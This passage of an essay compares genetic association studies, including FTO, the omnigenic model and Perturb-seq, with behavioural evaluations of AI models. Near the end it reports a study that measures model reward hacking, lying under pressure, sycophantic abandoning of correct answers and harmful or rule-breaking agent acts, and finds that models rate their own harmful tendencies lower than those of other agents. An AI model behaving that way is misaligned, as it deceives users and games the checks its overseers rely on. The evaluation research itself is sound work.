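The second premise of the argument from genetics, that GWAS have yielded little knowledge of mechanism, is partly false. In Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, the leading associations helped to reveal the role of autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own contents. Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues (2023), in *15 years of GWAS discovery*, argue that the method has realised its promise, with a remarkable impact on medicine and several other fields. Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, credit genetic association studies with tens of thousands of reproducible associations and some new mechanisms and drug targets, but find the vast majority of the associations difficult to interpret. The two assessments are compatible, because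 geneticists could explain a hundred associations, to the great benefit of medicine, and still have more than 99% of them left to explain.

### From a variant to a gene

An association links a stretch of DNA to a trait and has a direction. For example, people with a C at one position tend to be heavier than people with a T. To find the mechanism, geneticists must work out which variant in the stretch matters, which gene it affects, in what kind of cell, and what that gene does to the body.

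The first obstacle to identifying the causal variant is linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between neighbouring variants. If people nearly always inherit a block of variants together, adding participants who carry the same block hardly helps to separate the variants' effects. Statistical methods can shorten the list of candidates when some people carry only part of the block, but several often remain.

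Most of the candidates also lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Single-gene diseases mostly arise from variants that change a protein, and a biologist can often guess what goes wrong when a protein changes. The variants behind common diseases and traits like height mostly seem to change how much of a protein a cell makes, or when. Many lie in enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene that may be far away on the chromosome.

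The simplest guess is that a variant affects the nearest gene. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun, 2025) describes this rule as effective in practice, but it fails in some important cases. A better method is to measure how active each gene is in people who carry different versions of the variant. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024) reviews techniques that use such measurements to predict gene activity from DNA and then test whether the predicted activity is associated with the trait. These techniques point to a specific gene, but they still rely on association.

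Studies of how variants affect gene activity depend on measuring the right cells. All the cells in a body have nearly the same DNA, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different parts of it. Some enhancers work only at one stage of development or under certain conditions, such as when an immune cell encounters an infection. As of 2017, the known effects of variants on gene activity explained only a modest fraction of GWAS associations, possibly in part because studies had measured unsuitable cells or conditions.

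### The FTO locus

The best-known attempt to take all these steps concerns obesity. According to *FTO haplotyping underlines high obesity risk for European populations*, four independent teams found in 2007 that variants in a gene called *FTO* were strongly associated with body weight. *FTO* is still the strongest common genetic risk factor for obesity. The association came from a block of 89 common variants, all in parts of the gene that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein.

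*FTO* itself was the obvious candidate, and experiments on mice seemed to support it. Fasting reduced the gene's activity in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite, and altering its activity there changed how much the mice ate. But according to *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression*, mice with reduced *FTO* activity throughout the body had less fat even though they ate as much as other mice or more, apparently because they used more energy. Some researchers therefore began to look at fat tissue instead.

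In 2015 Melina Claussnitzer and colleagues proposed a mechanism, which *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants* describes. They compared the block of variants with maps of active DNA from 127 human tissue and cell samples and found a probable enhancer, 12,800 letters long, that was active in fat cells. Data on gene activity pointed more specifically to the precursors of fat cells, which can become white fat cells that store fat or beige ones that burn it to produce heat. Data on which stretches of DNA touch each other inside the cell suggested that the enhancer controlled two more distant genes, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, rather than *FTO*.

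Claussnitzer's team also singled out one variant from the 89, a position where some people have a T and others a C. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* summarises how it works. A protein called ARID5B can attach to the enhancer when the letter is a T, which keeps *IRX3* and *IRX5* fairly inactive. ARID5B cannot attach when the letter is a C, so the two genes become more active and more of the precursors turn into white fat cells. To test this, Claussnitzer's team edited the C to a T in fat cells from a person with the risk variant, which lowered the activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5* and made the cells produce more heat.

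This goes well beyond association, because the edit is an intervention in Woodward's sense and the account describes parts and how they affect one another, as mechanists require. Reaching that account took eight years, even for the strongest common association with one of the most heavily studied traits in medicine.

The explanation is still incomplete, and parts of it are disputed. A commentary with the same title as Claussnitzer's paper, *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, pointed out that nobody knew how *IRX3* and *IRX5* alter a cell's use of energy, or whether other variants in the block and other tissues also matter. It also suggested that *FTO* might play a part after all, since disabling it in mice has much the same effect on fat tissue as disabling *IRX3*. Later experiments conflict even on the direction of the effect. On Claussnitzer's account, more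 *IRX3* should mean fewer heat-producing cells, but *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* and *IRX3 Overexpression Enhances Ucp1 Expression In Vivo* report that it can increase heat production.

Timing might explain some of the conflict. *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells* reports that the risk variant increases the activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5* only during the first two days of a fat cell's development. An experiment that keeps *IRX3* active for weeks may therefore reveal little about the variant. The paper, written about a decade after the variant was identified, still treats how the two genes bring about the association as an open question.

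### The omnigenic model

In *An expanded view of complex traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) gave reasons to think that most results would be disappointing even if biologists had the time and money to study every associated variant as they did the one at *FTO*. They estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height. The median variant in the genome was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm per copy, about a tenth of the figure for variants that had passed the significance threshold.

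The locations of the variants were more surprising than their number. The variants that affect schizophrenia are only slightly concentrated near genes with a special role in the brain. Genes active in most tissues, including the brain, contributed more to its heritability in total than genes especially active in the brain, because there are more of them. When Boyle and colleagues sorted genes by function, the largest category, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins, contributed most to each of three diseases. Genes that were inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing.

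Boyle and colleagues explained this pattern with the omnigenic model, the hypothesis that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells affects a trait. A few core genes affect it directly, and the rest, called peripheral genes, affect it mostly by regulating the core genes. Cells regulate their genes through densely connected networks, so any active gene is probably only a few steps from a core gene. Because peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by a hundred to one or more, their tiny effects can add up to most of the heritability.

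Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, put the hypothesis into equations. Suppose that a trait has M core genes. Let α₁ be the amount by which one copy of a variant changes the activity of the first core gene, and let γ₁ be the change in the trait for each unit of that gene's activity. The variant's effect on the trait, Δ, is the sum of these products over all the core genes:

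Δ = α₁γ₁ + α₂γ₂ + … + α_Mγ_M

An invented example shows how peripheral genes can dominate. Suppose that height has ten core genes, and that one extra unit of activity in any of them adds 1 cm. Each core gene has one nearby variant that increases its activity by 0.5 units per copy, which adds 0.5 cm. Another 10,000 variants lie near peripheral genes across the genome. Each of these changes the activity of every core gene by 0.01 units, in one direction for seven core genes and in the other direction for three. The effects partly cancel, leaving (7 − 3) × 0.01 × 1 = 0.04 cm per copy.

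If both versions of a variant are equally common and people inherit the variants independently, each variant contributes Δ²/2 to the variance in height.

| | Variants near core genes | Distant variants, effects 7 to 3 | Distant variants, effects all one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variants | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Effect on height per copy | 0.5 cm | 0.04 cm | 0.1 cm |
| Variance from each variant | 0.125 cm² | 0.0008 cm² | 0.005 cm² |
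| Variance from all of them | 1.25 cm² | 8 cm² | 50 cm² |

In the 7-to-3 case, the distant variants account for 8 of the 9.25 cm² of genetic variance, or 86%, although each has less than a tenth of the effect of a variant near a core gene. If every distant variant moves all ten core genes in the same direction, their share rises to 98%.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar result with real estimates. In studies of yeast, flies, mice and people, roughly 60% to 90% of the heritable variation in a gene's activity comes from variants far from that gene, and they take 70% as typical. If a trait's core genes vary independently of one another, distant variants should also account for about 70% of the trait's heritability. If the core genes tend to vary together in ways that push the trait in the same direction, the share approaches 100%, because the number of pairs of core genes grows much faster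 than the number of genes, from 45 pairs for 10 genes to 44,850 for 300. Liu and colleagues think the second case is likely, though they had little data on how often it occurs. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* also found that distant regulation accounted for most of the differences in gene activity related to the metabolic traits.

The equation also suggests how genetics could predict traits without revealing the mechanism. A GWAS estimates Δ, which is all that is required to build a polygenic score. But an effect of 0.04 cm could come from one core gene whose activity rises by 0.04 units, from ten whose activity changes by 0.01 units each, some up and some down, or from many other combinations. Even a perfect estimate of Δ would not show which combination is responsible. To find the α's, researchers have to measure what happens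 inside cells.

### Disputes over core genes

Several geneticists objected to the model soon after it appeared. Nancy Cox and Barbara Franke thought the word "polygenic" already covered it, and Cox and others asked what exactly a core gene was. Xin He suggested that many variants might alter the general state of a cell without acting through any particular set of core genes. In their reply, *The Omnigenic Model* (2017), Boyle, Li and Pritchard agreed that He's alternative was plausible and could be true alongside their own. They had left the definition of core genes open because they doubted that one definition would suit every trait. If a precise one was necessary, they proposed the smallest set of genes such that, given their DNA and activity, information about other genes doesn't help predict the trait.

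Other critics doubt that the distinction is useful. Naomi Wray, a quantitative geneticist, says in Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* that the idea of a small set of identifiable core genes is a red herring for most complex diseases. She thinks these diseases may come from disturbances at innumerable places in the genome, together with the environment, and that researchers should not assume otherwise before they have the data. The geneticist David Goldstein was also unsure that diseases have to work through core genes, but he thought the model mattered a great deal for interpreting GWAS. In the early years, people took even a weak association as a reason to look for a treatment there, which was often a mistake if most weak associations come from peripheral genes.

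Boyle and colleagues themselves allowed that some diseases may have no core genes. The stricter definition Liu and colleagues later gave also classifies some genes oddly. It makes *PCSK9* peripheral because the gene works by regulating another gene's product. Its protein causes the breakdown of the receptors that remove cholesterol from the blood. Yet *PCSK9* is the target of successful cholesterol drugs, so a peripheral gene can still be important and a useful place to intervene.

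Under any such definition, it follows almost by logic alone that peripheral genes act through core genes. The empirical claims are that core genes are few, that they contribute little of the heritability, and that regulatory networks carry most of the rest. If a trait had 5,000 core genes, biologists could still separate them from the peripheral ones, but doing so would no longer make the trait much easier to understand. It is also uncertain how widely the effects are spread across the genome. Boyle and colleagues concluded that most stretches of 100,000 letters contribute to height, but Yengo and colleagues later mapped nearly all of the contribution of common variants to a much smaller part of the genome.

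Ratajczak and colleagues looked for signs of the regulatory networks in ulcerative colitis, another inflammatory disease of the gut, using experiments that had increased or reduced the activity of thousands of genes. About a third of the changes affected core genes differently from peripheral ones, which was not true of genes near GWAS associations or of random genes. This fits the model's prediction that peripheral genes can affect many core genes at once. But most of the core genes had been predicted by a machine-learning system trained on genes that cause related single-gene disorders and on maps of how genes interact. Genes picked partly for their similar positions in a network might respond alike for that reason, whether or not they cause colitis.

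### Urate, IGF-1 and testosterone

A better test would use traits whose core genes biologists already know. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) studied the blood levels of three substances: urate, a waste product that causes gout in excess; IGF-1, a protein involved in growth; and testosterone. The data came from UK Biobank and covered about 318,000 people for urate, 317,000 for IGF-1 and 289,000 for testosterone.

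The results for urate closely matched the textbooks. The kidneys control urate levels by moving urate between blood and urine, and an earlier review had listed ten genes involved in this transport. Eight of the ten lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a significant association, and six of the ten strongest associations in the genome were near one of these genes. Genes for making urate showed a much weaker pattern. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues inferred that people's urate levels differ mainly because of how their kidneys excrete urate, and only secondarily because of how much they produce.

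The match is partly circular, because biologists had first identified some of the transporters through earlier GWAS of urate. This makes the match weaker evidence that the method works, but it also means that GWAS had uncovered parts of the mechanism that physiologists had missed.

The GWAS of testosterone levels is perhaps the best example of one that helped to explain something. The associations in men and in women barely overlapped, and the genetic correlation between the sexes was about zero. In men, the brain monitors testosterone and signals the testes to make more when it is low. Many of the men's associations were near genes that are involved in this feedback or that affect SHBG, a protein that binds testosterone in the blood. More SHBG leaves less free testosterone, so the brain signals the testes to make more. In women, about half of the testosterone comes from the adrenal glands,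 which do not respond to these signals, and most of the strongest associations were near genes involved in making the hormone.

Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues then checked this account with a separate GWAS of luteinising hormone, which carries the brain's signal to the testes and ovaries. Variants that increased luteinising hormone tended to increase testosterone in men, with a genetic correlation of 0.27. In women the correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The sample had only 10,255 people and the evidence for the correlation in men was modest (p = 0.026), but the result agrees with earlier experiments on hormones.

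The pathways that made good sense accounted for only about 10% of the SNP-based heritability, the part of heritability that the measured variants account for together, so they are weaker evidence against the second premise than they first appear. The one large exception was the region around the transporter gene *SLC2A9*, which alone accounted for 20% for urate. The rest was spread across the genome. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues estimated that between 4,000 and 12,000 common variants affect each of these levels, and about 80,000 affect height. They consider these estimates conservative, and put the number for a typical one of the three levels at around 10,000.

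Educational attainment is probably a bundle of many simpler traits, each with its own genes, and this is a common explanation for why traits like schooling and diabetes have so many variants. It fits urate less well, because urate is a single small molecule and most of its heritability seems to act through a single organ, yet it has some 12,000 variants. Under the omnigenic model, the explanation would be that thousands of genes slightly affect how the kidney's transporters work. The study supports the claim that core genes contribute little, but it could not test whether regulatory networks account for the rest, because nobody had large enough data on gene regulation in the relevant cells.

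### Silencing genes one at a time

Ota and colleagues studied those networks directly for a few traits of red blood cells. They combined two sources of data. The first was a published Perturb-seq experiment on K562, a laboratory line of human leukaemia cells. In Perturb-seq, researchers silence one gene in each cell and then measure the activity of all the others. Ota and colleagues used results for 9,498 silenced genes, which gave them the kind of evidence about the α's that a GWAS lacks.

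The second source was the DNA of about 455,000 people in UK Biobank. Ota and colleagues mainly used rare variants that disable a gene altogether, rather than common ones. There is no doubt about which gene these variants affect, or in which direction. A person born with one broken copy of a gene also somewhat resembles a cell in which researchers have turned that gene down. Each variant is so rare that geneticists have to pool all the disabling variants in a gene to estimate the gene's effect.

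They focused on the average amount of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, in a red blood cell. If a gene switches on haemoglobin production in K562 cells, people with a broken copy should have less haemoglobin per cell. Across the 9,498 genes, how silencing a gene affected *HBA1*, one of the genes for haemoglobin, correlated with how a broken copy affected the trait (p = 3×10⁻⁷). Of the ten genes with the largest effects in people, seven had a detectable effect on *HBA1*, and for all seven the effect in people was in the direction the experiment predicted.

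Ota and colleagues sorted genes into 60 "programs", groups whose activity rises and falls together, and worked out which genes control each program and which programs affect the trait. The resulting map traces the amount of haemoglobin per cell mainly to three processes: haemoglobin production, cell division and autophagy. Broken copies of *SUPT5H* have one of the largest effects of any gene. The map suggests this is because the gene increases haemoglobin production and holds back both autophagy and one phase of cell division, all of which raise the amount of haemoglobin per cell. For the leading genes, the map gave the right direction of effect in 43 of 59 cases, which is well above chance, but it is far from a complete account of how red blood cells work.

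The autophagy program also gave a surprising result that bears on probes. Genes that controlled the program's activity tended to affect haemoglobin per cell, but the genes in the program had no effect on average. Ota and colleagues concluded that the program's activity was only a proxy for what the cell was doing and was not on the path from the controlling genes to the trait. A biologist who had only observed the cells could have spent a long time studying the wrong genes.

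Ordinary GWAS associations were less useful. They were about twice as common as expected near the 200 genes with the strongest control over *HBA1*, while genes that stood out in the analysis of disabling variants were about six times as common as expected among those 200. Ota and colleagues therefore made progress on mechanism largely by turning from common variants to rare ones and from observation to experiment. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out that the standard analysis of experiments like theirs gives the total effect of silencing one gene on another, including effects that pass through other genes, so it does not show that the first gene acts on the second directly.

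The choice of cells also limits which traits the map can explain. K562 cells descend from cancerous precursors of red blood cells. Ota and colleagues compared the DNA accessible in K562 cells with the genetics of 468 traits and found a significant match only for traits of red blood cells and their immediate precursors. The experiment revealed almost nothing about the numbers of lymphocytes and eosinophils, which are white blood cells. It gave some signal for IGF-1 and body mass index, apparently because they depend on genes for cell growth that many kinds of cell share. For schizophrenia, researchers would presumably need nerve cells, perhaps several types at several stages of development.

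Work on other cells has begun. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* describes a similar experiment that targeted 7,664 genes in about two million human T cells (a type of immune cell) from donors rather than a cancer line. Work on heart cells has found less so far. *Scalable in vivo cardiac functional genomics with compressed AAV-Perturb-seq* tested 123 sets of genes for links to GWAS results. Each set consisted of genes that responded when a particular gene was silenced in heart cells. Only seven links were found, even at a lenient threshold that would allow about one in five to be false.

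### Genetic evidence and drug approvals

Drug development offers a different measure of what GWAS have achieved. A company that makes a drug against a protein assumes that changing the protein will change the disease. If a variant in or near the protein's gene is associated with the disease, the drug should be more likely to work. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first clinical trials to approval as programmes without it. In 2015, Matthew Nelson and colleagues had estimated that genetic support roughly doubles the chance of success.

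The advantage was larger, about 3.7 times, when the evidence came from single-gene disorders, where the responsible gene is usually clear. For evidence from GWAS, it grew with geneticists' confidence that they had identified the right gene. The size of the variant's effect on the trait made little difference. That effect depends on how much the variant changes the gene, and a drug can change the gene's product far more. For example, common variants near the gene for the enzyme that statins block alter cholesterol only slightly, while statins lower it a great deal.

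Genetic support is only associated with success. Companies do not choose at random which drugs will have it, and the diseases geneticists have studied closely may also be better understood in other ways. Most drug candidates fail, so even a chance of success 2.6 times as high may be well below one half. Still, an advantage this large would be hard to explain if people had learned nothing about causes from GWAS. These studies have often identified something worth changing, which requires knowing the gene but not every step between the gene and the disease.

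### What turned associations into mechanisms

In each of these successes, researchers had information that no GWAS could have given them. For urate and testosterone, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues already knew from decades of physiology which organs and genes to look at, so they could recognise what an association near a kidney transporter meant. Nobody has a comparable list for schizophrenia. GWAS have led to one partial mechanism for the disease, in which variants of the *C4* genes affect how the developing brain prunes the connections between nerve cells. But in a study that found 108 significant regions, no functional category of genes stood out overall. Rare, damaging variants did point to genes active at the connections between nerve cells.

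Rare variants are more informative because natural selection tends to remove variants that seriously damage an important gene, or at least to keep them rare. The common variants that a GWAS detects best therefore often have little effect on the most important genes, and a GWAS will miss a vital gene if no common variant affects it.

Researchers got the decisive information about *FTO* and red blood cells by intervening, in the first case by editing one letter of DNA in a fat cell and in the second by silencing thousands of genes in K562. These cases help to separate three possible reasons why mechanisms have been scarce: GWAS find only associations, traits have a great many small causes, and experiments on people are slow or forbidden. The *FTO* work took eight years for one region of the genome, whereas a single Perturb-seq experiment covered nearly every active gene in a cell line. In Gladstone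 Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Mineto Ota likens GWAS to a map that shows where a journey begins and ends but leaves out the roads. Experiments can now find some of the missing steps quickly, which suggests that the difficulty of experimenting was a large part of the problem. That difficulty should be smaller for AI models, because researchers can intervene on them much more freely.

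Cheaper experiments do not reduce the number of causes a trait has. The biology of urate is about as simple as that of any trait geneticists study, yet most of its heritability lies outside the pathways anyone can describe. Biologists can explain how the kidney moves urate into the urine, and roughly why one person's transporters work better than another's if the difference lies in *SLC2A9*. For the thousands of other variants, they have at best a general account of how such small effects could reach the transporters, and they have traced the route for almost none of them.

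## What large-scale behavioural tests predict about models

Large behavioural evaluations of AI models predict a lot, sometimes with very little information about the model. This supports the third premise of the argument from genetics, which holds that evaluations and probes share the features that made GWAS good at prediction and poor at revealing mechanisms. But some behavioural tests are experiments, in which a tester changes one detail of a question at a time, and the premise doesn't apply well to them.

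### A few factors behind many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a researcher who knows some of a model's scores can guess the rest. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this pattern into a forecasting method. They collected the scores of 77 open models on benchmarks in areas including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models, then another that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised mathematics and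 programming, brought the total to about 97%.

To predict how models will do on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the results of models that have already tried it. With a single component S, the curve is

accuracy = σ(βS + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose that β is 2 and α is −1. Models with S = −1, 0, 1 and 2 will then get 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% of the questions right. The score rises fastest between S = 0 and S = 1, so someone who tests only a few models may think that the ability appears suddenly there. The results of weak models can still be enough to work out where this steep part lies, because the curve has only two unknown numbers.

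Ruan and colleagues tried this on abilities that other researchers had described as emerging unpredictably, such as unscrambling words. They fitted the curves to weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of stronger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 that held up well when they checked them against 20 newer models that September. They could even predict GPT-4's scores as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from the results of considerably weaker models.

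The method uses a weighted sum, as a polygenic score does, but its inputs are more like traits than genes. A doctor could predict people's weight very well from their height and waist measurement without learning how the body stores fat.

Later studies of newer models have also found a dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, but also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge.

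### Is the general factor a cause?

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The pattern could come from a single ability that all the tests use, or from something that improves many separate abilities together. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow up. Similarly, AI models' scores on different tests could correlate because many separate abilities improve in larger and newer models.

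Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for each model's number of parameters (the values set during training). A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size. This seems a little strong, since size leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained and the tasks are still correlated after the adjustment.

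Kearns's preferred analysis treats size as an influence on the abilities and stretches the scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. The dominant factor then splits into factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Stretching the scores without adjusting for size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The change of scale therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, but a real cause should not depend on the scale used to record its effects.

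Predictive accuracy doesn't show which factors are real either. Kearns withheld one task at a time and used the weaker results on it to predict the stronger ones. The average squared error was 1.156 with Kearns's factors, 1.473 with components like those of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 with size alone. Both sets of "abilities" predicted much better than size, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

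*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. Developers now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead, which accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu also tested whether the four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks for agents, measure anything distinct. They did not form a separate factor in the factor analysis. Yet three factors predicted a withheld economic benchmark slightly better than one factor did, at least with the linear methods that worked best. The extra factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, so what they captured was not specific to economic work. The number of factors that best summarises a set of scores may differ from the number that best predicts them.

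On the interventionist account, the general factor would be a cause if changing it changed the scores. But there is no single way to raise it, just as there is no single way to raise a polygenic score. A developer can train a model for longer or on more computer code, and each choice will affect the benchmarks differently. Computing power is a better candidate for a cause, because developers choose how much to use in training. Within each family of models trained in a similar way, Ruan and colleagues' main component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of that computing power. The factor is probably best understood as a summary of the effects of many such choices on the scores.

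### Matching demands with abilities

Factors also depend on the models in the sample, so they may change when researchers add new ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by describing the questions first. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or modelling other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it without her knowing might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

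A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of the questions right. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher, and fit an S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower the 62% to below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3. New models would not change it either, because the estimate uses only one model's results.

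Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models. Each program takes a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these programs with others that used the wording of the question instead. The table gives each program's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random question the model got right above a random one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

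| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings program predicts no better than the fine-tuned language model, but it took four seconds to train for each model under test, while the language model took 300 hours. On new benchmarks, the ratings program has the advantage. The program based on a summary of the words does slightly worse than guessing on them, presumably because it learned which topics went with failure in the old benchmarks. Polygenic scores similarly lose accuracy when geneticists apply them to people of another ancestry. The ratings program also loses accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for models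 that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, its AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks.

*ADeLe*, a later summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. But AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions, and it was lower for GPT-4o on new tasks (0.852) and new benchmarks (0.826).

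### Do ability profiles explain failures?

Zhou and colleagues say that their method allows causal explanation as well as prediction. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will probably fail, and they explain this by its ability on the second scale, which is lower than the question demands.

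One might object that a low ability can't explain why the model fails at level 4, because an ability of 2 just means that the model gets about half of the questions at level 2 right and fewer at higher levels. The explanation would be circular, like that of Molière's doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

However, the profile is more informative than the doctor's answer, because it picks out one demand among many. Suppose a model fails an exercise of ten simple additions, all of which it has to get right. Zhou and colleagues have a separate scale for volume, the amount of work in a question, so the profile may point to volume, not arithmetic, as the cause. If that is correct, the model should succeed when the additions come one at a time, and giving it smaller numbers should help much less. This answers the question of what would have happened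 if things had been different, which is what Woodward asks of an explanation. Engineers explain some accidents in the same way. If a bridge built for 10 tonnes collapses under a 15-tonne lorry, the overload explains the collapse, even to someone who knows nothing about steel, but it doesn't explain why the bridge could carry only 10 tonnes.

Profiles can also explain why a model's scores differ between benchmarks. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another. The profile shows that the second test is more demanding, or requires other things such as specialised knowledge.

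The evidence for particular explanations is weaker than the evidence for the predictions. Zhou and colleagues sorted existing questions rather than rewriting them to change one demand at a time. In their collection, some demands nearly always rise together, so it is hard to tell which one causes a failure. They also found that six of the 18 scales predicted about as well as all of them, so the predictions cannot confirm that the full set divides abilities correctly.

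The names of the scales may also mislead. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a model with a high score on a test of understanding other minds may be matching patterns from similar tests in its training data, in which case it may fail in new situations. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length did better on questions about other minds, but the researchers had only about 300 such questions and advise caution.

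### Self-reports and the average of other models

People want to predict a model's propensities as well as its abilities, including whether it tends to flatter, lie or break rules. A very capable model might do any of these or none. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities alongside abilities. Asking a model about its propensities may be the easiest way to learn about them.

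*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared fifteen ways of predicting a model's behaviour, using nine evaluations and twelve models, some of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. Each evaluation covered a range of situations. The one on sycophancy, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, for each school or university subject. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with these rates across subjects, so a good prediction was higher for subjects in which the model gave in more often.

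A model's estimate of how often it would misbehave in a described situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with its actual behaviour. Showing the model its own record in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19, and showing it the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But models shown the same questions did just as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general. The average measured behaviour of the other models in the same situation was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53, and it didn't require asking the model anything.

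| Behaviour | Self-report | Self-prediction with the test questions | Average of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Answering correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Abandoning correct answers | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Harmful acts by agents in staged conflicts | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
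| Policy violations by agents (one of two tests) | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Average over all nine evaluations | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The average behaviour of other models predicts a model's behaviour because some situations make nearly all models go wrong. Someone could similarly predict whether a stranger will wear a coat tomorrow by counting the coats on the street today. The forecast will usually be good, but because it uses no information about the stranger, it is the same for everybody and will be wrong about a person who never wears a coat.

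Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour is specific to it rather than shared with other models. Let r be the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share specific to the model is then 1 − (r/c)². If r is 0.89 and c is 0.94, the share is about 0.10. The estimates were about 0.04 for answering correctly and 0.10 for reward hacking, but as high as 0.97 for policy violations by agents. The average of other models therefore predicts poorly the behaviours on which models differ most, and a company choosing between two models would most need predictions of those behaviours.

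A test may correlate strongly with later behaviour yet reveal little about the particular model being tested. Geneticists had a similar problem with genetic scores for education, which owed much of their predictive power to family background. They could detect this by comparing siblings. AI researchers can similarly check whether a test predicts anything that the average of other models misses. Models' direct self-reports did not detectably improve on that average, but their predictions of their own behaviour added a little when they could see the test questions.

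The models' answers about themselves were also biased: when they had only a description of the situation, their estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most recent models in the study did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than the smaller ones, although the uncertainty is large enough to hide a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants behave, and that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own habits.

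### Changed set-ups and rare behaviour

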